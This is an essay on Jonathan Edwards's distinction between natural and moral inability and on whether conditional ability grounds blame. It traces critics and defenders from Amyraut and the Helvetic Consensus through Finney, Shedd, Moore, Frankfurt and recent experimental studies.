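Edwards said that the proud prisoner had the power to leave his cell because he could easily do so if he pleased. This is conditional ability, the ability to do a thing if one chose to. His nineteenth-century critics answered that conditional ability is not enough to make someone blameworthy. They held that a sinner who cannot will to obey God cannot obey him, even if he would obey if he willed to.

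### Three American critics

In his 1839 *Review of Edwards's "Inquiry into the Freedom of the Will"*, the philosopher Henry Tappan granted that Edwards's view seems to suit a courtroom, since no judge would acquit a man for pleading, "I did the evil because I had the will to do it." But he argued that, on Edwards's theory, a thief who lacks the will to be honest can get it only from a motive, which he cannot give himself. Tappan thought it useless to tell the thief that he can if he will, because "he cannot if he don't will".

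Tappan also did not think it helped to say that the thief might have done otherwise if he had willed to, since earlier causes had already settled what he would will. According to Tappan, people blame a wrongdoer because they suppose he had the power to do right. If they learned that this power meant only that a different choice would have had different results, they would either doubt the philosophy or lose their sense of guilt.

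He also argued that on Edwards's theory nobody could try to reform. A man cannot will against his strongest desire, because his will is his strongest desire. He could call up new motives only if he already had a motive for doing so, and then his reform would just continue a causal sequence that had already begun.

This argument is much weaker. Edwards had said that people can act now against choices they expect to make later. He added that a choice that comes from a passing occasion is fairly easy to prevent, because one can often foresee the occasion and avoid it. A man who shouts at his children whenever he comes home hungry can eat before he leaves work. His shame about yesterday gives him the motive, and the fact that he was already ashamed doesn't make his effort less real. Tappan is right only about a man who has no motive at all to change. On Edwards's view, such a man will make no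 effort.

Charles Finney (1792–1875), the leading American revival preacher of his time, used Edwards's own principles against him. As Finney, in *Natural Ability*, put the case:

1. God's commands require acts of will, as Edwards himself said.
2. Natural ability, in Edwards's sense, is the power to carry out what one has already willed.
3. So natural ability does not enable anyone to do what God commands.
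4. Only the ability to will rightly could do that, and Edwards says that sinners lack it.

Finney concluded that Edwards's natural ability "is no ability at all". He thought natural inability was also irrelevant, since a man who wills to lift his paralysed arm has already done his duty. He complained that preachers told sinners they could no more will rightly than create themselves, and then told them that their guilt consisted in this inability, because it was merely moral.

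The second step is not quite fair to Edwards, who also counted defects of understanding as natural inability. Someone with no means of learning about a benefactor, for example, is naturally unable to be grateful to them. So natural ability does matter to duties of the heart. But a person can have it and still be unable to feel grateful, which is the point of Finney's fourth step.

Finney then argued that Edwards's term "moral inability" could mean one of two things. If it means that a person lacks the motives that would cause a right choice, it is a natural inability, because nobody can do what he is by nature unable to will. If it means only that the person does not make the right choice, it is simply disobedience. Edwards would accept the second description, since he had argued that moral inability to obey is disobedience. But then "the sinner cannot obey" means no more than "the sinner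 does not obey". Edwards also believed that the sinner's disposition makes his disobedience certain, and Finney asked how anyone could be to blame for that.

Daniel Whedon (1808–1885), a Methodist editor, based his book *The Freedom of the Will* (1864) on the claim that no one is responsible for a choice without the power to have chosen the opposite. Newhall wrote in *Whedon on the Will*, a friendly review from the same year, that Whedon thought Edwards had confused freedom of the will with freedom of outward action. Whedon wrote, "In will, alone of all existences, there is an alternative power." He argued that electricity can produce only one effect in given conditions, but a will can produce any of several. His answer to why a will produces one choice and not another was that such causes simply work this way, and that nobody can explain why any cause produces its effect.

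The comparison with electricity is not exact. We may not know why electricity behaves as it does, but we can explain why lightning struck today and not yesterday, because the conditions differed. On Whedon's theory, a woman could accept or refuse a job in the same conditions, so those conditions don't explain why she accepted. Whedon also argued from people's sense of responsibility that they could have chosen the opposite. Edwards had denied that responsibility requires this, citing God and Christ as counterexamples, so someone who agreed with him would need a separate argument for Whedon's premise that it does.

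### Shedd and the wounded traveller

Finney and Whedon objected to Edwards's distinction because they thought that God's commands imply a power to obey them. William Shedd, a Presbyterian theologian in New York, believed as firmly as Edwards that fallen people cannot turn to God without grace. Yet he made much the same objection in *William Shedd (1820-1894) on the Distinction Between Moral and Natural Inability*, a set of extracts from his *Dogmatic Theology*. He called it a "truism" that the sinner can obey God if he is inclined to. For Shedd, the important question was whether the sinner can produce the inclination he lacks, and Edwards always said that he cannot. Shedd concluded that the sinner's natural ability "consists of everything necessary to efficient power except efficiency itself".

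Shedd borrowed an illustration from the French Catholic writer Blaise Pascal, in which a traveller badly wounded by robbers sends for three surgeons. The first says that only God can restore him. The second says that the traveller has the strength to get home. The third agrees that he has the strength, because "you still have your legs", but admits under questioning that he will never walk unless God helps him. The third surgeon uses the words of the second but agrees with the first. Shedd thought that Edwards did the same when he denied that sinners were "unable", in the proper sense of the word, to obey.

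The editor who posted these extracts in 2012, a defender of Edwards, replied in his notes that Pascal's story does not fit the sinner. He wrote that telling a man with severed nerves that he has legs enough to walk is mockery, because the man's inability is physical. He is right that the traveller is naturally unable to walk in Edwards's sense, since he wants to go home but physically cannot. The story still supports Shedd's narrower point that having part of what an action requires does not make a person able to do it, but it does not show that the sinner should be excused as the traveller is.

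Shedd proposed separating capacity from ability. Anyone is capable of having smallpox, but only someone who has caught the infection is able to have it. In the same way, a sinner has a mind and a will, so he is capable of loving God, but he is not able to do so. Shedd suspected that many people who spoke of natural ability meant only this capacity.

He also thought that ability works differently in the body and in the will. A man can have the strength to lift a hundred pounds and never decide to use it. The will has no such unused ability, because it is always inclined towards something. So "Ability to love, is love itself", and no one can have the ability to love God without loving him.

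The editor found this odd, since we would not say that John must love Mary because he is able to. This view also weakens Shedd's own complaint. If being able to love God is the same as loving him, then "the sinner is unable to love God" means only that he does not love God, which is as much a truism as Edwards's sentence. To describe the helplessness he believed in, Shedd had to add that the sinner cannot change from one inclination to the other.

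Shedd also accused Edwards of inconsistency for calling moral necessity a real necessity while denying that moral inability is a real inability. The charge fails because Edwards says in *Of the distinction of natural and moral Necessity, and Inability* that neither "necessity" nor "inability" keeps its ordinary meaning when applied to acts of will, since both ordinarily imply an unsuccessful effort.

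Shedd blamed sinners for a different reason. He thought Edwards should have followed the Reformed creeds, which generally denied that inability always cancels obligation, and traced the sinner's inability to the sin of Adam, in which Shedd believed the whole human race had acted. The editor points out that Edwards did deny that inability always cancels obligation, since he thought only natural inability does. But if Shedd is right that natural ability is no real power, the sinner's guilt depends entirely on whether human beings freely acquired their bad inclination, which is a separate question.

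### What "if he will" means

Edwards answered the objection that the sinner cannot will. He took "unable" to mean unable even if one wills, so he called it "a downright contradiction" to say that someone is unable to will.

The contradiction is real, but it does not show that the sinner is able to will rightly. By the same reasoning, a stone would be kind if it were kind, but nobody thinks a stone is able to be kind. Edwards can answer that the sinner, unlike the stone, has "faculties of mind, and a capacity of nature". This difference is important, but it has nothing to do with the words "if he will".

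One of Edwards's defenders drew a distinction that helps explain why those words sound convincing. In *Whedon and Hazard on the Will*, an article in a Princeton journal in 1864, Atwater admired the treatise but admitted that several of its main terms were ambiguous. Edwards includes desires and affections when he defines the will, but in his arguments he often means only the power to choose and to act on the choice. Atwater thought the arguments were unanswerable if "will" had the narrow meaning and confused if it had the wide one.

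In the narrow sense, "He can pay his debt if he will" means that he will succeed in paying if he decides to. This is informative because it is true of a rich miser and false of a bankrupt. "He can love God if he will" is false in the narrow sense, since people cannot make themselves love someone just by deciding to, as Edwards's examples of people who wish they loved God show. In the wide sense, it means that he will love God if his heart inclines to love God. That is certainly true, but it leaves open whether his heart could incline that way.

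Conditional ability works well for outward acts, such as writing a letter or giving up a bottle, but not for love and hatred, which matter most in the Reformed account of sin. Edwards's opponents had the stronger argument here. He can still claim that nothing in the sinner resembles the prisoner's locked door, but he should not call this an ability to love.

Atwater also wanted writers to replace "necessity" with "certainty", the word Edwards had preferred in his letter on Kames. But Tappan could restate his complaint in those terms. If it is certain that the thief will choose to steal, and nothing he can do will change that, he still has reason to ask why he is to blame.

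### Moore, Chisholm and Lehrer

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore restated conditional ability without the theology in his *Ethics* (1912). He observed that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five minutes, though he had done neither. Moore suggested that the difference was that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but would not have run the two miles even if he had chosen to. In this sense, a person could have done otherwise even if everything has a cause.

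Moore saw that someone would ask whether the person could also have chosen differently. One of his suggestions was that the person would have chosen differently if he had chosen to make that choice. But this raises the same question about the earlier choice, as Edwards had argued against people who held that free choices must themselves be chosen. Moore was not sure that he had captured everything people mean by free will.

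The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm replied in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964), which cites Edwards alongside Moore. He imagined a man who shoots someone. Perhaps the man would not have shot if he had chosen not to shoot. But if he could not have chosen not to shoot, he could not have done anything else. "He would have acted differently if he had so chosen" can therefore be true when "he could have acted differently" is false, so the two cannot mean the same thing.

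Keith Lehrer's *Cans without Ifs* (1968) describes a man who is offered a bowl of small, round, red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take a sweet, he would take it, since nothing is wrong with his hand. But he is unable to take one, because his aversion keeps him from choosing to. Most philosophers now think examples like this refute the simple version of Moore's analysis.

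Phobias raise a more practical problem for Edwards. Suppose a woman who is terrified of dogs sees one knock down a neighbour's child. Her legs work, and she would reach the child if she chose to, but she stands at the gate shaking. Edwards counted affections such as fear as acts of the will, so her inability is moral. A man beside her also stands still, because he does not care what happens to the child. If moral inability never excuses, she has no more excuse than he does, which very few people would accept.

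Edwards could answer that they have different hearts. The woman longs for the child to be safe and the man does not, so his inability comes from something worse. That is probably right about the two people. But Edwards had said that only a lack of understanding, strength or opportunity excuses. The woman has all three, and we still partly excuse her because she is terrified. To excuse her, he must either count some states of the will as excuses or treat her terror as a natural defect, like a weak heart. If he treats it as a natural defect, he needs a way to tell which strong feelings are defects and which are faults. "She could if she would" does not give him one, because it is true of both her and the man.

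### Abilities as dispositions

Some recent philosophers have tried to keep Moore's idea without his definition by starting from dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it. So a disposition can be present even when the corresponding "if" statement is false. In *Masked Abilities and Compatibilism* (2008), Michael Fara proposed that a person is able to do something if she has the disposition to do it when she tries. On this view, she can keep the ability in circumstances that prevent her from using it.

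This alone does not settle Lehrer's case. The man might well take the sweet if he tried, but his trouble is that he cannot try. In *Free Will Demystified* (2004), Kadri Vihvelin extended the idea to choosing. She treated free will as a bundle of dispositions that people use to consider reasons and choose in the light of them. A phobia damages some of these dispositions, but an ordinary motive does not. A thief who prefers the money to his honesty can still weigh reasons, even if the causes of his choice made it certain. In the same way, a glass on a high shelf remains fragile even if it is certain that nobody will ever knock it off.

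This account helps Edwards with the thief. He might have left the money alone if he had remembered the victim's face, which is some evidence that he had the disposition to be honest. The sinner who cannot love God is a harder case. Reformed theologians hold that no reasons, however well presented, will bring him to love God unless grace changes him first. He therefore seems to lack the disposition to love God, just as a glass that would not break however hard anyone struck it would not be fragile.

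A Reformed theologian could say that the sinner has kept the faculties with which Adam loved God, and that corruption stops him from using them as foam around a glass stops it from breaking. But then his "ability" means that he would love God if his corruption were gone. This capacity, which Shedd described, distinguishes the sinner from a stone or a sheep, but it is far from what most people mean by "You could have done it."

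### Recent Reformed restatements

In *Excusing Sinners and Blaming God* (2018), a defense of Calvinism, the philosopher Guillaume Bignon distinguishes two versions of the principle that a person is to blame only if he could have done otherwise. The first requires an unconditional ability to do otherwise. The second requires only that he could have done otherwise if his desires had been different. Bignon rejects the first and accepts the second. He argues that familiar excuses, such as being locked in or physically forced, do not show that blame requires more than conditional ability, because a person in chains could not have done otherwise even if his desires had been different.

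Bignon makes conditional ability a requirement for blame but does not claim that it is enough, so Lehrer's example does not refute him. His position is more careful than Edwards's, but he must explain what else excuses the woman who fears dogs, since she meets the requirement. Bignon denies that mental illness excuses people merely because it determines what they do. If he is right, a critic who wants to extend the same excuse to every determined choice must show that ordinary motives resemble the phobia in the respect that makes us excuse it.

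The editor of the extracts from Shedd defends a smaller claim. It would be unjust for God to require a man to fly to the moon by flapping his arms in order to be saved. The editor says Edwards meant only to show that the command to repent is different, because no physical barrier prevents anyone from repenting. Arminians had claimed that it is a contradiction to say that God requires what people cannot do. Edwards's distinction answers that charge, but someone who accepts the answer may still think the requirement unfair.

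A reader of the editor's page suggested replacing "moral inability" with "culpable inability", which would at least make clear what is in dispute. The editor doubted that this would persuade any Arminian, and it would not. But the reader had noticed that the word "moral" can make it seem as if the distinction already proves the sinner is to blame, when it only describes the kind of inability he has.

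### Drunkards and addicts

Edwards's drunkard, like the gambler who hands over his bank card, may take steps while sober to prevent his next bout and still drink out of habit. Edwards also allowed that "reason may resist present acts of the Will" and fail, so the drunkard may know as he raises the glass that he is doing something stupid. But Edwards did not count this as his will resisting itself, since at that moment he prefers to drink.

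The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave inner conflict a larger place in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about which of their desires move them to act. Frankfurt described two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist his craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always loses. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to bring it back if it faded. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on, whereas the unwilling addict is moved by a craving he wants to resist.

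Edwards's account puts the willing and the unwilling addict in the same class, since each is morally unable to refrain. The willing addict supports Edwards's main claim, because he seems to be to blame although he could not have chosen otherwise. The unwilling addict is a problem for Edwards, because what he does is so unlike what he wants for himself. The Westminster Confession describes the unconverted as "altogether averse" to spiritual good, which makes them resemble the willing addict. The convert it describes, who wills good but also wills evil, is closer to the unwilling one. In Romans, Paul says that he does the evil he does not want to do, and adds, "it is no more I that do it, but sin that dwelleth in me."

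A Reformed theologian might therefore follow Frankfurt and say that people are to blame for what they endorse. But it is hard to explain why endorsement should matter so much. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own any more than the craving does. A man may also endorse a desire only because he has lived with it for thirty years and given up fighting it. Edwards avoids this difficulty by saying that all of a person's desires are his, but he then has trouble explaining why the unwilling addict deserves more sympathy than the willing one.

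Frankfurt had earlier attacked the principle on which Whedon built his case. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he imagined a man called Jones who decides for his own reasons to do something wrong. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black wants him to do it and can make him. Black will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he seems just as much to blame as if Black had not existed.

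Defenders of the principle answered by asking how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign makes the decision certain, then something had already determined Jones's choice, and a libertarian will not agree that he is to blame. If no sign makes it certain, Jones can still decide the other way before Black can stop him. The example is therefore unlikely to persuade a libertarian. For others, it is some evidence that people care more about why Jones acted than about whether he had an alternative, as Edwards thought.

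### Being open to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed another test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They said that a person is responsible only if the way he makes his decision is responsive to reasons and is his own, which depends partly on his past. When he decides in that way, he must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and there must be some possible situation in which he would act on a good reason for doing otherwise. He need not be able to do otherwise in his actual situation.

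Some of Edwards's examples pass this test easily. He wrote that a very lustful man may be unable to control himself "in the absence of such and such restraints", which implies that he might control himself if they were present. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant described a man who calls his lust irresistible, and had no doubt that the man would restrain himself if he were to be hanged outside the house immediately afterwards. Such a man is morally unable to resist in Edwards's sense, since his motives make his choice certain, but his desire responds to reasons.

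Many addicts are open to reasons too. *Incentives improve outcome in outpatient behavioral treatment of cocaine dependence* (Stephen Higgins and colleagues, 1994) reports a study of 40 patients. Those who received vouchers for clean urine tests stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, against 6.0 weeks for those who received the same counselling without vouchers. The vouchers were worth much less to the patients than the health, money and family life they were losing, but they were immediate. As Edwards said of his drunkard, a near pleasure pulls more strongly than a larger, distant one. The result suggests that addiction often makes it harder but not impossible to respond to reasons.

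The test is too easy to pass in other cases. Alfred Mele described a man called Fred, who is so afraid of leaving home that he will not attend his daughter's wedding next door. Fred would run outside if the house were on fire, so there is at least one reason on which he would act, and he passes the part of the test about acting on reasons. But most people would not blame him much for missing the wedding. It seems that openness to reasons comes in degrees, and that blame should decrease with it. This view fits the woman who fears dogs better than either Edwards's division between natural and moral inability or a rule that anyone who could have been moved is fully to blame.

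Edwards similarly said that a moral agent must be able to respond to moral motives. Fallen people, as the Reformed describe them, respond to many. They keep promises, feel guilt and stop drinking for the sake of their children, so a theory based on reasons can blame them for lying or stealing. It is less clear that the theory can blame them for failing to love God. A threat of hell may get a man to church, but Edwards said that the fear of hell is not love. If nothing except grace would ever produce that love, the man does not respond to the reasons for loving God, even if he responds well to other reasons.

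Edwards would reply that the man understands those reasons but dislikes what they support. On his view, someone who understands a good reason and is unmoved by it is worse than someone who cannot understand it. This seems right about a cruel man who sees that he is hurting someone. It is harder to accept about a man whose indifference no experience could have changed, and who, according to the Reformed, was born with it like everyone else.

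### How people judge inability

Edwards claimed that ordinary people blame those who will not act and excuse those who cannot. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments on judgements of this sort, in which people read short stories about someone who could not do what morality seemed to require. The experiments varied the type of inability, how long it lasted and how much it prevented. Whatever the type, participants tended to say that the person still had the duty. But the person's ability made a large difference to how participants judged blame.

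These results support the Reformed theologians on commands more than on blame. Most participants did not accept that "ought" implies "can", but they did seem to think that blame requires ability. Vladimir Chituc and colleagues qualified the finding about duty in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016), where most participants said that a man ought to keep a promise he could no longer keep, but only if the inability was his own fault. Augustine and Shedd, who traced the sinner's inability to a fault, might have welcomed this result.

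Another study came closer to the difference between natural and moral causes. In *Explaining Away Responsibility* (2005), John Monterosso, Edward Royzman and Barry Schwartz asked college students and suburban residents about people who had behaved badly. Some stories traced the behaviour to a physical cause, such as a chemical imbalance, and others to an experience, such as having abusive parents. The stories also varied in how often people with the same background behaved the same way. Participants excused the behaviour more when the cause was physical, and the regularity of the connection mattered less. This fits Edwards's claim that natural and moral necessity differ mainly in what they connect. But having abusive parents is not a motive, so the study tested his distinction only indirectly.

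Eddy Nahmias and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, asked students about an act that was certain to happen. In the story, a supercomputer uses the laws of nature and the state of the world to predict that a man called Jeremy will rob a bank. It makes the prediction before he is born, and it is never wrong. In one survey 76 per cent said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and in another 83 per cent said he was to blame. These figures suggest that most people do not think certainty alone removes blame. However, the students may have assumed Jeremy could still have changed his mind, since the story did not say he was unable to. A closer test of Edwards's view would tell participants that Jeremy was unable to want anything else, and then ask whether they still blamed him.

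## Natural ability and the duty to repent, from Saumur to Princeton

The words "if he will" also troubled preachers. Reformed ministers believed that nobody repents without grace, yet every Sunday they preached to people who, as far as they could tell, had not received it. Most thought they should call everyone to repent and believe, because Christ had sent his disciples to preach to everyone, but they disagreed about whether to add that everyone was able to. People may see no point in trying if they hear that they are unable, and may think they don't need grace if they hear that they are able. The distinction between natural and moral inability seemed to let a preacher avoid both results, and French theologians were using it for this purpose more than a century before Edwards.

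### Amyraut's "if they will"

John Cameron (1580–1625), a Scot, taught for two years at the Protestant academy at Saumur in western France. His pupil Moïse Amyraut (1596–1664) became one of the academy's leading theologians. Amyraut held that Christ died for all people on condition that they believe, although God gives faith only to those he has chosen. The church historian Philip Schaff says in CCEL's *The Helvetic Consensus Formula* that Cameron prepared the way for this doctrine. Trueman, in *Amyraldianism*, explains the doctrine as an answer to the Arminian complaint that Reformed theologians restrict God's will to save.

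But a pardon on condition of faith seems of little use to people who cannot believe, and Lutheran critics thought that God would be mocking them by offering it. Amyraut therefore needed a sense in which everyone who hears the gospel can believe it.

Amyraut sometimes wrote that "men can believe, if they will". Some readers found this absurd, because willing to believe seems to be believing already. Others found it dangerous, because it seemed to credit the fallen will with some power. In *A Declaration of the Faith of Moïse Amyraut*, he defended the phrase by considering what could prevent someone from believing.

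One obstacle to belief is not having heard the gospel. Just as nobody can see without something to look at, someone who has only a confused idea of the gospel cannot believe it distinctly, however much he wants to. A person who has heard it clearly does not have this excuse. A damaged organ can also stop someone from doing what he wills. Nobody would tell a blind man that he can see if he wills, because seeing needs eyes as well as a will. But believing takes place in the mind and will alone, so no damaged organ can stop someone who wants to believe from believing.

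An unbeliever might also say that he is not clever enough to believe. Amyraut replied by comparing two lessons. In the first, a geometry teacher presents the Pythagorean theorem. A slow student may badly want to understand the proof and still fail, so nobody would say that he can understand it if he wills. In the second, a philosopher urges his students to be temperate. They understand him easily, and if they go on drinking and chasing pleasure, they cannot blame slow wits or a hard subject, because only their desires stand in the way. Amyraut thought that the gospel resembles the second lesson, because it offers something good to love as well as something true to accept.

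The comparison explains why a teacher would be patient with the slow geometer and angry with the drinker. It explains ability less well, since some students do give up drinking after a lecture on temperance, whereas Amyraut was sure that no one ever believes without the Holy Spirit. He dealt with this by distinguishing a remote power to believe from a proximate one. People have the remote power because their minds are made for recognising truth. They lack the proximate power, which could actually produce faith, because corruption always blocks it. So a person cannot believe while his mind stays darkened, but could if it were free. Similarly, a woman who has taken a sleeping pill knows how to drive but cannot drive tonight. The remote power is roughly the capacity that Shedd later distinguished from ability.

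Amyraut thought that people could be blamed for disobeying God only if they still had the faculty to obey. If God had entrusted everyone's eyes to Adam, and Adam had put them out, he argued, it would still be unjust to punish Adam's descendants for not seeing. So he did not think that Adam's sin alone could justify God's commands to people who lacked that faculty. The defect obstructing it must also be the kind that Aristotle called wickedness. Infancy, madness and senility excuse people, but wickedness does not, and Amyraut added that the greater it is, the less it excuses. Edwards relied on the same thought when he argued that moral inability cannot excuse.

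In Amyraut's last example, which borrows an image from the book of Jeremiah, God commands an Ethiopian to change the colour of his skin and to believe the gospel. Left to himself, he is equally certain to fail at both. He has an excuse only for the first failure, because he could not change his skin however much he wanted to, whereas only his own mind and will keep him from believing. Here too Amyraut anticipated Edwards, who argued that moral necessity can be as strict as natural necessity and differs from it in what it connects.

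Amyraut was less convincing when he said that believing is "in our power". He defined a thing as in our power if our mind and will alone are to blame when we fail to do it. By that definition the Ethiopian has the power to believe, but only because Amyraut has already assumed that the Ethiopian is to blame for not believing, so the argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

French national synods examined Amyraut's teaching in 1637, 1645 and 1659 and did not condemn it. The historian Roger Nicole, quoted by Sam Storms, judged that Amyraut was not an Arminian and that he held to the "radical inability" of fallen people despite his distinction.

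### The Swiss reply of 1675

Swiss theologians were less tolerant. French ideas were reaching Geneva through books and students, and in 1675 Johann Heinrich Heidegger of Zurich drew up the Helvetic Consensus Formula against these ideas, with help from Turretin and Lucas Gernler of Basel. Ministers in the Reformed cantons had to accept it. In the preface, Heidegger politely called his opponents venerable brethren.

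Canon XIX in Heidelblog's *Helvetic Consensus Formula* says that God "earnestly and sincerely calls" those who hear the preaching. The Swiss therefore agreed with Amyraut that a minister should invite his whole congregation to believe. In canon XXI they allowed that the inability to believe "may, indeed, be called moral", since it concerns a moral being and a moral matter, but they insisted that it is also natural, because people have it from birth and only the Holy Spirit can remove it. In canon XXII they called it inaccurate and dangerous to describe the inability as moral but not natural, and to add that people can believe if they want to and that faith somehow comes from themselves.

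These charges only partly fit Amyraut. He did say that people can believe if they will, but he denied that anyone produces faith unaided. He also granted that the inability is natural in the sense of being present from birth, but he preferred to call it "moral" so that sinners would have no excuse. Kevin DeYoung, writing for The Gospel Coalition, argues that the Swiss were guarding against the idea that people can produce their own faith, and were not rejecting the distinction outright. The wording of canon XXI supports him. Others have been harsher, and the Covenant Protestant Reformed Church still calls Amyraut's distinction "dangerous".

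Much of the quarrel comes from the word "natural". Shedd separates two of its meanings. If "natural" means "given by God in creation", the sinner's inability is not natural, because God did not make people unable to love him. If it means "present from birth", the inability is natural, because the Reformed believed that everyone since Adam inherits it. Shedd says that older Calvinists used both "natural" and "moral" and explained which sense they meant. The Westminster ministers, for example, wrote that God frees the convert from his "natural bondage under sin".

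Amyraut and the Swiss could agree on both senses of "natural" and still disagree about what to tell people. The Swiss reasonably feared that people who heard their inability was "not natural" might think it was an acquired habit they could drop. Amyraut worried that people who heard it was natural might compare it to a club foot and stop feeling guilty.

Edwards's definition matches neither sense exactly. He asked whether a person who willed to succeed would still fail, and when the obstacle was a bad disposition he called the inability moral, however early it began. His definition avoids the ambiguity as long as readers remember it, but few people understand "natural" that way.

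The Formula lost its authority within about fifty years. Nicole notes that Turretin's son was among those who did most to get rid of it.

### Did Edwards learn the distinction from Saumur?

The French distinction reached England. Joseph Truman was a minister near Nottingham who lost his post in 1662, when the restored monarchy expelled Puritans from the Church of England. In *A discourse of natural and moral impotency* (1671), he credited the distinction to others. Paul Helm, in *Joseph Truman's Discourse* (2022), quotes him as saying that it is "much insisted on by the French Protestant Divines". Truman thought that even learned theologians who ignored it would "speak like children" about these controversies.

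The last step, from France or England to Edwards, is much harder to trace. Schaff says in a footnote that Edwards knew the theology of Saumur through the Swiss theologian Stapfer, but gives no evidence. Edwards quotes Stapfer in *Original Sin* on the imputation of Adam's guilt, a subject on which another Saumur professor had caused controversy. He could therefore have met Saumur's ideas in Stapfer, but the quotation doesn't show that he learned this distinction there. He also admired Turretin, who had helped to write the Formula against the French, and he could have found the distinction in English books. The similarity between his arguments and Amyraut's makes some connection plausible, but no direct link is documented.

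Atwater went further in *Modern Explanations of the Doctrine of Inability* (1854) and said that whatever was true in the distinction had been familiar to theologians since the time of Pelagius. He was answering Americans who claimed that Edwards had invented it and that they were his heirs. He was right that it was old, but he also said so because he distrusted any doctrine that seemed to belong to one region of one country.

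### Edwards's friends and pupils

Joseph Bellamy (1719–1790), a Connecticut minister who had studied with Edwards, used the distinction in *True Religion Delineated* (1750), which has a preface by Edwards and came out four years before *Freedom of the Will*. Bellamy held that fallen people keep all the natural powers they need to love God but have no disposition to do so. Since God's law requires people to love God only with the powers they have, Bellamy concluded that the law is fair and that their inability to keep it makes them more guilty.

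Samuel Hopkins (1721–1803), who had also lived and studied with Edwards, drew a practical conclusion that shocked many ministers. New England preachers commonly told the unconverted to pray, read the Bible and come to church in the hope that God would have mercy on them. In 1765 Hopkins argued against the Boston minister Jonathan Mayhew that God has promised nothing to people who do these things without repenting. He held that a minister should tell the sinner to repent now, because the sinner is naturally able to do so and lacks only the will. He also said that a man who studies his Bible and stays impenitent is guiltier than before, since he is resisting more light.

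This follows fairly well from Edwards's account of sincerity, but it leaves the listener in a difficult position. A farmer convinced that he does not love God would hear from Hopkins that he can love God, that only grace will ever make him do so, and that God has not promised to answer a prayer for grace made without repentance. The farmer would know his duty but not how to begin. Hopkins would have said that asking how to begin is itself a way of evading the duty.

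John Smalley (1734–1820), Bellamy's pupil, wrote two sermons on Christ's saying that no one can come to him unless the Father draws them. In Atwater's summary, Smalley affirmed a real inability, which only grace can overcome, and argued that people are to blame for it because it is moral. Atwater approved of this, but objected to a few passages in which Smalley seemed to treat the sinner like someone who could perform some outward act but does not feel like it. He objected more strongly to Smalley's account of how sin blinds the mind and how the Holy Spirit enlightens it, which he thought mistaken or confused.

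Atwater then offered a test that he thought everyone in the dispute could accept. An inability excuses a person only if it would remain in someone whose heart was perfect. A child could not govern a nation even if he were as holy as the angel Gabriel, so nobody can blame him for failing. The sinner's inability to love God would vanish if he were holy, so it does not excuse him.

This test is better than asking whether a person could act if he willed, which did not separate the woman who was too frightened of dogs to help a child from the indifferent man beside her. The woman might still have frozen if she had been a saint, because a terror of dogs is not a moral fault, whereas the man would have helped. But the test works only for someone who already knows which states of mind are moral faults, and Atwater thought the chief American disagreements were about that.

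### Fuller and the Baptists

Some English Calvinists solved the preacher's problem by denying that he should call everyone to believe. In the eighteenth century the London Baptists John Gill and John Brine argued that the unconverted have no duty to put saving faith in Christ. Brine and others reasoned that Adam before his fall had neither the power nor any need to believe in a saviour. His descendants had therefore not lost that power through his sin, and God could not fairly demand saving faith of them. They still owed God obedience to the moral law, so a minister who agreed could warn his hearers about their sins.

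Andrew Fuller (1754–1815) grew up in this kind of church. When he was sixteen, he rebuked a member of his congregation at Soham, Cambridgeshire, for getting drunk. The man answered that he could not keep himself from it. Fuller told him that he could, and that he was only making excuses. The church then argued about what power people have to avoid sin. The pastor, John Eve, tried to settle the matter by saying that people have power over their outward behaviour but not over their hearts. The quarrel went on until Eve resigned.

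According to *Moral and Natural Inability*, Fuller and his friends took the distinction largely from *Freedom of the Will*, which he first read in about 1777. He made it central to *The Gospel Worthy of All Acceptation* (1785). He called natural ability "the power of the hand" and moral ability "the power of the heart". Shedd points out that Fuller had found this contrast in Gill. Fuller held that the unconverted have natural ability but not moral ability. He said that natural ability is not enough, since a person with no disposition to do good will not do it.

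So Fuller told people that they ought to believe and that their own fault prevented them, but not that they could convert themselves. He answered the argument about Adam by saying that faith in Christ comes from the same love of God that Adam owed. Adam had no occasion to trust a saviour, but anyone with a heart like his would trust one on hearing of him. This is a good reply, because a general duty can require new acts in new circumstances. A woman who promises to look after her father owes him help with an illness that neither of them had heard of when she promised.

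If everyone who hears the gospel has a duty to believe it, Christians have a strong reason to make sure that people hear it. In 1792 Fuller became the first secretary of the Baptist Missionary Society, which sent William Carey to India the next year.

### Taylor's power to the contrary

Nathaniel Taylor (1786–1858), who taught theology at Yale, gave "natural ability" a much stronger meaning. In a sermon to the Connecticut clergy in 1828, he said that sin consists in a person's own free choice of something other than God as his chief good. Taylor held that human nature makes it certain that everyone will choose this way, but that nobody has to. A sinner always has what he called "power to the contrary", an unconditional ability to choose God instead. Edwards had denied that anyone has such an ability, and Fuller's power of the hand did not include it.

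A preacher who agreed with Taylor could tell people without qualification that they were able to repent that evening. He could also say that none of them would without the Holy Spirit, because Taylor affirmed that their refusal was certain. Taylor thought that certainty is compatible with a power to do otherwise, and there is no contradiction in this, since an honest treasurer may have every opportunity to steal and still be certain not to.

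Taylor's view is harder to believe when it covers everyone. If every person who has ever lived could turn to God without special help, Taylor had to explain why not one has done so. He attributed this to human nature, but a feature of human nature that keeps everyone from using that power looks very much like an inability.

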